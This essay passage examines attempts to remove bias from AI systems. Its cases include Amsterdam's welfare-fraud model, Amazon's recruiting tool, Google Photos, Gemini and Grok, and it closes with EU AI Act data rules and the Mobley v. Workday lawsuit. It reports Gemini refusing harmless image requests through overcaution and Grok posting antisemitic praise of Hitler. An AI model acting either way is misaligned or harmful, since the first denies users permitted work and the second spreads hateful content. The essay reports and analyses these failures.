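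The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, though its purpose was to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it, but in November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

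The decision sent applicants back to caseworkers who, by the city's own figures, were biased against the same two groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that going back to caseworkers was also a decision with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, pointed out that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

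### Why the bias changed direction

Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 pilot applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, 22 per cent, about one time in seven. If the model had wrongly flagged 195 women and 160 men, the percentage gap would be the same, but chance would produce one at least that large less than one time in 25. The earlier gap of 14 per cent against men was smaller, so the model may never have had much bias by sex in either direction. Chance is a less convincing explanation for nationality, because the original gap between Western and non-Western applicants was so large.

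The people in the pilot also differed from those in the training data. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. If half of the training cases but only 7 per cent of real applications deserved investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 would mean about a 9 per cent chance that the application deserved investigation. The pilot's results weren't that bad, but such a mismatch would explain why the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, though that would not necessarily have removed the new bias.

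The training data contained only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate, which may explain why the original model's bias was the opposite of theirs. If caseworkers referred women for investigation on weaker grounds than they did men, a larger share of the women's investigations would have found nothing. A model trained on the results would rate applicants resembling those women as low risk and flag men more often. No one has tested this explanation.

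The city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgement. Experts rechecked old applications in the first test, while enforcement staff handled live cases in the pilot. If the two groups had different standards for what deserved an investigation, the measured bias could have changed even if the model treated applicants as it had before. The pilot's pattern matched the caseworkers' pattern, which suggests this may have happened.

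Reweighing itself can also overshoot. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested it on 3,000 sets of invented data in which every label was correct. In one version, a minority made up 20 per cent of the people and had a base rate of 13.5 per cent, against 10 per cent for everyone else. For a simple model that uses group membership as a feature, reweighing moves each group's scores by

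logit(overall base rate) − logit(group's base rate), where logit(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

The overall rate is close to the majority's, so the minority's scores move much further. Here the minority's scores shift by −0.26, which lowers a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 43 per cent. The model missed 37 per cent of the minority's true cases, up from 31 per cent. That increase accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness, while overall accuracy hardly changed. With a decision tree model, the groups' miss rates were almost equal before reweighing, and reweighing created a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction.

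The shift depends on the base rates in the training data and stays the same when new people apply. If nationality was less closely related to errors among the 2023 applicants than in the old investigations, a correction that was right for the old data would have been too large for the new applicants. This could explain why Smart Check looked fair in testing and then wrongly flagged more Dutch applicants. But Smart Check didn't use nationality as a feature, so reweighing had to work through features correlated with it, and Ionescu and colleagues warn that the effects may be different in that case.

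Overshooting can't easily explain the reversal between men and women, because the city never reweighed by sex, and the gap against men remained after reweighing. Something else must have caused it, whether a change in the applicants, a change in the people judging them or chance in a small sample. The city could have distinguished between these explanations by also running the original model on the pilot applications and having the same experts judge a sample of applications that neither model had flagged.

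Even a correction of the right size might not have achieved what the city wanted. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says that developers can satisfy a requirement such as equal selection in countless ways, many of which don't serve its purpose. The city could have met its requirement by levelling down, which in this case means wrongly flagging more Dutch people.

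### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon's failed hiring tool is a standard example of bias through proxies. Most of what the public knows about it comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. In 2014 a team began building programs to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés, most of which came from men.

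By 2015 the company had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but people on the project could not be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. There were tens of thousands of terms, so the team was unlikely to be able to check every combination that might reveal an applicant's gender. Later accounts, including that of Darapaneni and colleagues, say the models did discriminate in other ways. Reuters reported only the risk, and did not say whether the preference for "executed" came before or after the edits.

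Amazon's project ended because of poor performance as well as bias. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, and executives had lost hope by early 2017. A hiring tool that worked well but favoured men might have been harder to give up. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

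### A word that Google Photos would not use

In 2015, soon after Google released its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Two former employees blamed a shortage of Black people in the training photographs. They also said that Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before its release.

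Google stopped its photo app from using the label "gorilla" at all. A 2018 *Wired* article, copied in the AI Incident Database, reported that the company was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". For The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), reporters tested the app again on a collection of 44 images. Their searches found cats and kangaroos, but no primates except lemurs. Google told them that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

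The block did what Google wanted, and few people need to search their photographs for gorillas. Margaret Mitchell, who later co-founded the company's Ethical AI group, supported it for that reason. Google says it has since diversified its image collections. But because the app never shows the label, users can't tell whether this fixed the underlying fault.

A block also works only for errors that someone has already found. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reported that in 2020 Google software labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When researchers put a light overlay on the same hand, the label changed to "tool". Google apologised and began showing "gun" only when the software's confidence in that label was high, again changing the output for one word. Blocks also stop harmless searches and are easy to get around.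 Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* reported in August 2026 that the app refused a user's searches for "cannabis" but returned pictures of it for "hemp".

### Gemini's Vikings and Grok's instructions

Image generators had often drawn a narrow range of people, and Google tried to prevent this when its chatbot Gemini began generating pictures of people in February 2024. Google overcorrected, and Gemini produced Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and apparently refused some requests for images of white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reported. Three weeks after the launch, Google paused all images of people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) names Elon Musk among the critics who called the company "woke".

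Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He gave two causes, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. The effort to vary the people in pictures did not account for requests that clearly called for no variety, and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

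A varied group is a sensible answer to a request for "a doctor", because the user hasn't said which doctor. Far fewer answers are accurate for a German soldier in 1943, but Google had applied the same rule for variety to both kinds of request. Testers who asked only for doctors and chief executives would have missed the problem, so they also needed to try requests for which variety was wrong.

xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong in July 2025 after a correction for a different perceived bias. Musk had complained that it parroted established media. New instructions told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks on the social network X.

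The company deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims. In its apology, it blamed a software change that had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. On this account, Grok was partly copying extremist users, much as Tay had in 2016. Outsiders can't tell which instruction contributed most to Grok's behavior. The case fits the experiments in which the effects of anti-bias prompts varied unpredictably with the rest of the input.

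### Who noticed, and how deep the fix went

| | Who noticed the fault | What the developers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | The city's own testers, before and during the pilot | The weights of training examples | Different gaps in live use; the city stopped |
| Amazon | The company | How the models treated certain words | Abandoned |
| Google Photos | A user | Which labels the app could show | No such label, and no apes found in 2023 |
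| Gemini | Users | The range of people in its pictures, then access to the feature | Wrong pictures, then a pause |
| Grok | Users | Its instructions | xAI withdrew an instruction and apologised |

Amsterdam retrained its model and still found bias in the pilot, while Google's shallower fix, blocking a few words, has prevented the original insult. But Google needed to prevent one recognisable mistake, whereas Amsterdam needed the right balance of errors across groups whose members the model couldn't identify directly.

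Public complaints work quickly against offensive pictures and posts because users can see the fault, but they are a poor safeguard against allocative harm. One picture of a Black Nazi soldier is enough to show that something is wrong, and anyone can post it online. A woman whom Smart Check wrongly flagged had no way of knowing that it wrongly flagged men less often. In both cases where a model sorted applicants, the organisation had to compare groups itself to find the bias.

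### The attempts nobody writes about

These five cases do not show that attempts to remove bias usually fail, because journalists rarely write about models that treat people fairly. Suppose 100 organisations try and 80 succeed. If journalists write about half of the failures and one in 40 of the successes, readers will see ten failures and two successes.

One success became public by accident. Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and the company fixed the fault before any customer could use the feature. The New York Times learned of this from a former employee while reporting on the failure of Google Photos. Amsterdam opened its files while it was still confident that Smart Check was fair, and a city with doubts might not have done so. Independent studies could correct some of this imbalance in which cases become public, but *Applied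 and Filtered* finds comparatively few of them for public employment and welfare systems in use, and research on the German employment service evaluated models that the service never deployed.

Case reports also lack a comparison group. Nobody knows how many women Amazon's recruiters would have rejected without the tool, or whether Gemini would have caused as much offence if it had drawn only white people. Amsterdam came closest to having a comparison, because it had assessed its caseworkers before the pilot. But Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced them during the pilot, which would have made it impossible to compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human also reviewed each application. For a fair comparison, the city would have had to investigate a random sample of applications, which would have subjected more innocent people to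 the investigations it was trying to spare them.

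## What developers report and what the law requires of them

Bhargava's proposal treats developers as teachers. Schoolteachers usually know their subject, have some say over what they teach, and have a contract that sets out their duties. Developers may lack that knowledge or authority, and their legal duties are still being defined.

### What product teams reported in 2018

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then analysed 267 responses to an anonymous survey. The participants included engineers, managers and designers who worked on products such as chatbots, web search and automated essay scoring.

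Academic researchers studying fairness had mostly taken the training data as given and looked for better algorithms. Most of the interviewees thought it was more important to improve the data, and they wanted help collecting it. An engineer who worked on essay scoring said the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the team's data. The engineer wanted a way to find more without paying people to score every essay.

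Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73 per cent had collected more training data, the most common remedy. This figure represents only about 40 people, and it doesn't show whether the remedy worked.

Sometimes teams didn't know enough to collect the right data. Customers complained that one image-captioning system misidentified major celebrities from some countries. A developer said it was hard to fix this by adding pictures because nobody on the team knew what all these celebrities looked like. Another team, which worked on automated hiring, had no record of people's sex or ethnicity. It built a program to guess them from names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it because it was buggy.

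The survey suggests that such problems were common.

| | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Team has some control over data collection and curation | 65% | All respondents |
| Team considers fairness at that stage | 58% | Those with some control |
| Team has found possible fairness problems in its products | 49% | 63% of respondents |
| Team may have problems it hasn't detected | 80% | Those whose teams had found none |
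| Team has measures of fairness to track | 23% | 26% of respondents |
| Team gives fairness a lot of priority or more | 21% | All respondents |
| Team gives fairness no priority at all | 36% | All respondents |

About nine in ten of the people asked had found a problem or suspected one (third and fourth rows combined). Matthias's responsibility gap depends on people being unable to know what their machine will do. Most of these respondents already had a suspicion to follow up, so their companies could hardly claim not to have known. But many interviewees worked on fairness in their own time, and most said their organisations generally didn't reward it. A software engineer said a team finds out about a fairness problem when "someone raises hell online".

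Nobody checked these answers against the products. Holstein and colleagues deliberately contacted teams whose products had received bad press, and asked participants to pass on the invitation. They think their participants may therefore have been unusually motivated. If so, typical teams were probably doing less. But many contacts refused interviews because they feared leaks to the press, and those who refused may have known about worse problems.

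The survey also predates the current generation of chatbots. A team that builds a product on another company's language model may choose the prompts and some fine-tuning examples but none of the pretraining text, so fewer teams may now control most of what their system learned.

### Leaving it to the next module

Software engineers build large programs from *modules*, pieces that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about how working this way affects responsibility. The engineers often felt that the questions in ethics guidelines were outside their power, ability or responsibility, and tended to think that someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with them.

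Suppose one company trains a general language model, a second turns it into a tool that ranks résumés, and an employer buys the tool. The first company doesn't know that anyone will use its model for hiring, the second can't inspect the pretraining text, and the employer can't inspect anything. If the rankings are biased, each has a reasonable excuse, and the applicant has nobody to complain to. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is particularly hard to avoid here because engineers use other people's modules so that they don't have to think about them.

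Interviews with 27 people can show how engineers reason about responsibility, but not how common this reasoning is or whether it makes products more biased. They suggest that Bhargava's appeal to developers' sense of responsibility may fail even with conscientious people. The law can address this by assigning duties to particular companies in the supply chain.

### What Article 10 requires of training data

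The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between a *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a *deployer*, which uses a system in its work. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, including software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide who gets welfare.

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train and test these systems. They must:

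- keep track of their design choices, where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it
- state their assumptions about what the data measures
- look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination
- take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must suit the people and places the provider intends the system for.

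This comes close to turning Bhargava's practical claim into law. If the Act had applied to the American health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the duty to state assumptions would have required the program's developers to write down that they were using the cost of care to measure the need for care. Somebody might then have asked whether hospitals spent the same on equally sick Black and white patients.

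Article 10 doesn't specify which measure of fairness a provider should use, so a city in Amsterdam's position would still have to choose one. Data can also meet the standard without producing a fair model. Görge and colleagues, who designed their text-balancing method with the Act in mind, found that models fine-tuned on the altered text didn't consistently do better on bias tests. They also complain that standards and codes of practice give no concrete guidance on finding and reducing bias in text.

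Article 10 of the Act was due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance.

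### Permission to collect sensitive data

A provider can't compare ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to them, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, among other things. The restriction does not cover age or sex, so biases against women or older people are legally easier to look for.

The AI Act already contained an exception, and the amendment widened it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out the current version. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet six conditions:

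1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. They limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. They control who can see it and document access.
4. They don't let other parties have it.
5. They delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.
6. They record why they needed it.

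This exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. Since July 2026, providers of other AI systems and models can use it too, as can deployers. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter test.

Some of the conditions may make bias harder to correct. An employer that finds a gap between ethnic groups in a hiring tool's results can't send the underlying records to the vendor that could retrain it, though it could presumably send totals, as Amsterdam did for reporters. Having to delete the data also creates a difficulty. In Amsterdam, one bias disappeared in testing and a different one appeared in live use. A team that had deleted its data on ethnicity would have to collect it again to detect the new bias.

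Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, but explicitly does not oblige them to look for bias. A company can therefore choose not to use the permission to check whether its low-risk chatbot treats ethnic groups differently.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

American courts are considering whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and had been rejected every time. In one case he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. His résumé listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He also alleged that Workday's tools incorporated technology from pymetrics, the company whose models Bommasani and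 colleagues audited.

Workday replied that American discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it was neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If companies had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview, Workday could be liable as their agent.

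The judge distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She saw no reason to treat a delegated decision differently because a program makes it. Otherwise, she reasoned, a firm would be liable if its staff calculated lower pensions for women, but not if it sold the employer a program that did the same.

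At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the employer didn't know and the vendor couldn't be liable, nobody would be. This responsibility gap comes from how people read a statute, so a court can close it without deciding whether anyone can predict what a learning machine will do.

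The ruling decided only whether the case could continue, so the judge had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate and allowed the claim of *disparate impact*, which concerns practices that seem neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group.

In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reports that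 they allege Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features, each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data Workday had to hand over doesn't include it. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

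Workday adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. By the plaintiffs' figures, Workday's recruiting software handled about 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If a feature halved a group's chance of an offer, the group's failure rate would rise from about 92 to 96 per cent, a change that individual applicants would hardly notice.

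Mobley's own record is also hard to interpret. At the average rate, an applicant would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But chances vary widely between applicants, and someone whose résumé fitted the jobs poorly could easily be rejected that many times without any bias. Showing disparate impact will probably require comparing each group's outcomes at each position, as Bommasani and colleagues did.

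### The case for holding deployers responsible

There are good reasons to place much of the duty on the customers who deploy a tool, even though Workday has an obvious interest in arguing that they make the decisions. A deployer decides whether to use the tool, for what purpose and with what cut-off. When courts use reoffending scores to help set the length of sentences, the developer may have designed the scores for something else. A deployer also sees the people who actually apply. Amsterdam could not have learned from its old investigations alone that Smart Check would wrongly flag women more often in 2023.

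Job applicants usually deal with the employer using the software and may never learn who made it. An employer that risks being sued has a reason to demand evidence from vendors before buying. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so they could put considerable pressure on the company if they all asked for results by race and age.

However, 11,500 organisations would then each have to look for faults that the vendor could find once. Many probably have too few applicants to get a clear result, whereas the vendor could pool records from many similar jobs. No single employer could have discovered the systemic rejection that Bommasani and colleagues found. A deployer that finds a bias can change a cut-off or stop using the tool, but usually can't retrain it.

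If Workday is an agent, its customers remain liable alongside it, because employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also explicitly bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. The European rules divide responsibilities more clearly.

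| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | American law on discrimination in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must check training data for bias and act on what it finds | May be liable if employers delegate decisions to its software |
| Deployer | Must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it | Liable, even if it delegated the decision |
| Private user | No duties | No duties |

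De Kai would also give private users a share of responsibility, but neither body of law does. Recruiters who use a screening tool at work are different, because their employer is responsible for what they do.

Both systems also place the duty mainly on companies, whereas Bhargava wants individual developers to feel responsible. The appeals court that covers California has ruled that individual supervisors aren't personally liable under two of the main discrimination statutes. It reasoned that an employer that has to pay damages will quickly correct the employee who caused them. For a biased model, correction would mean giving engineers the time and data to look for bias, which most of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees lacked in 2018.

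Engineers may still have moral duties that no court enforces. An engineer who suspects that a hiring model gives lower scores to older applicants can report her suspicion even if she has no authority to collect their ages. If her manager then refuses to investigate, the manager and the company bear most of the blame for what happens next.
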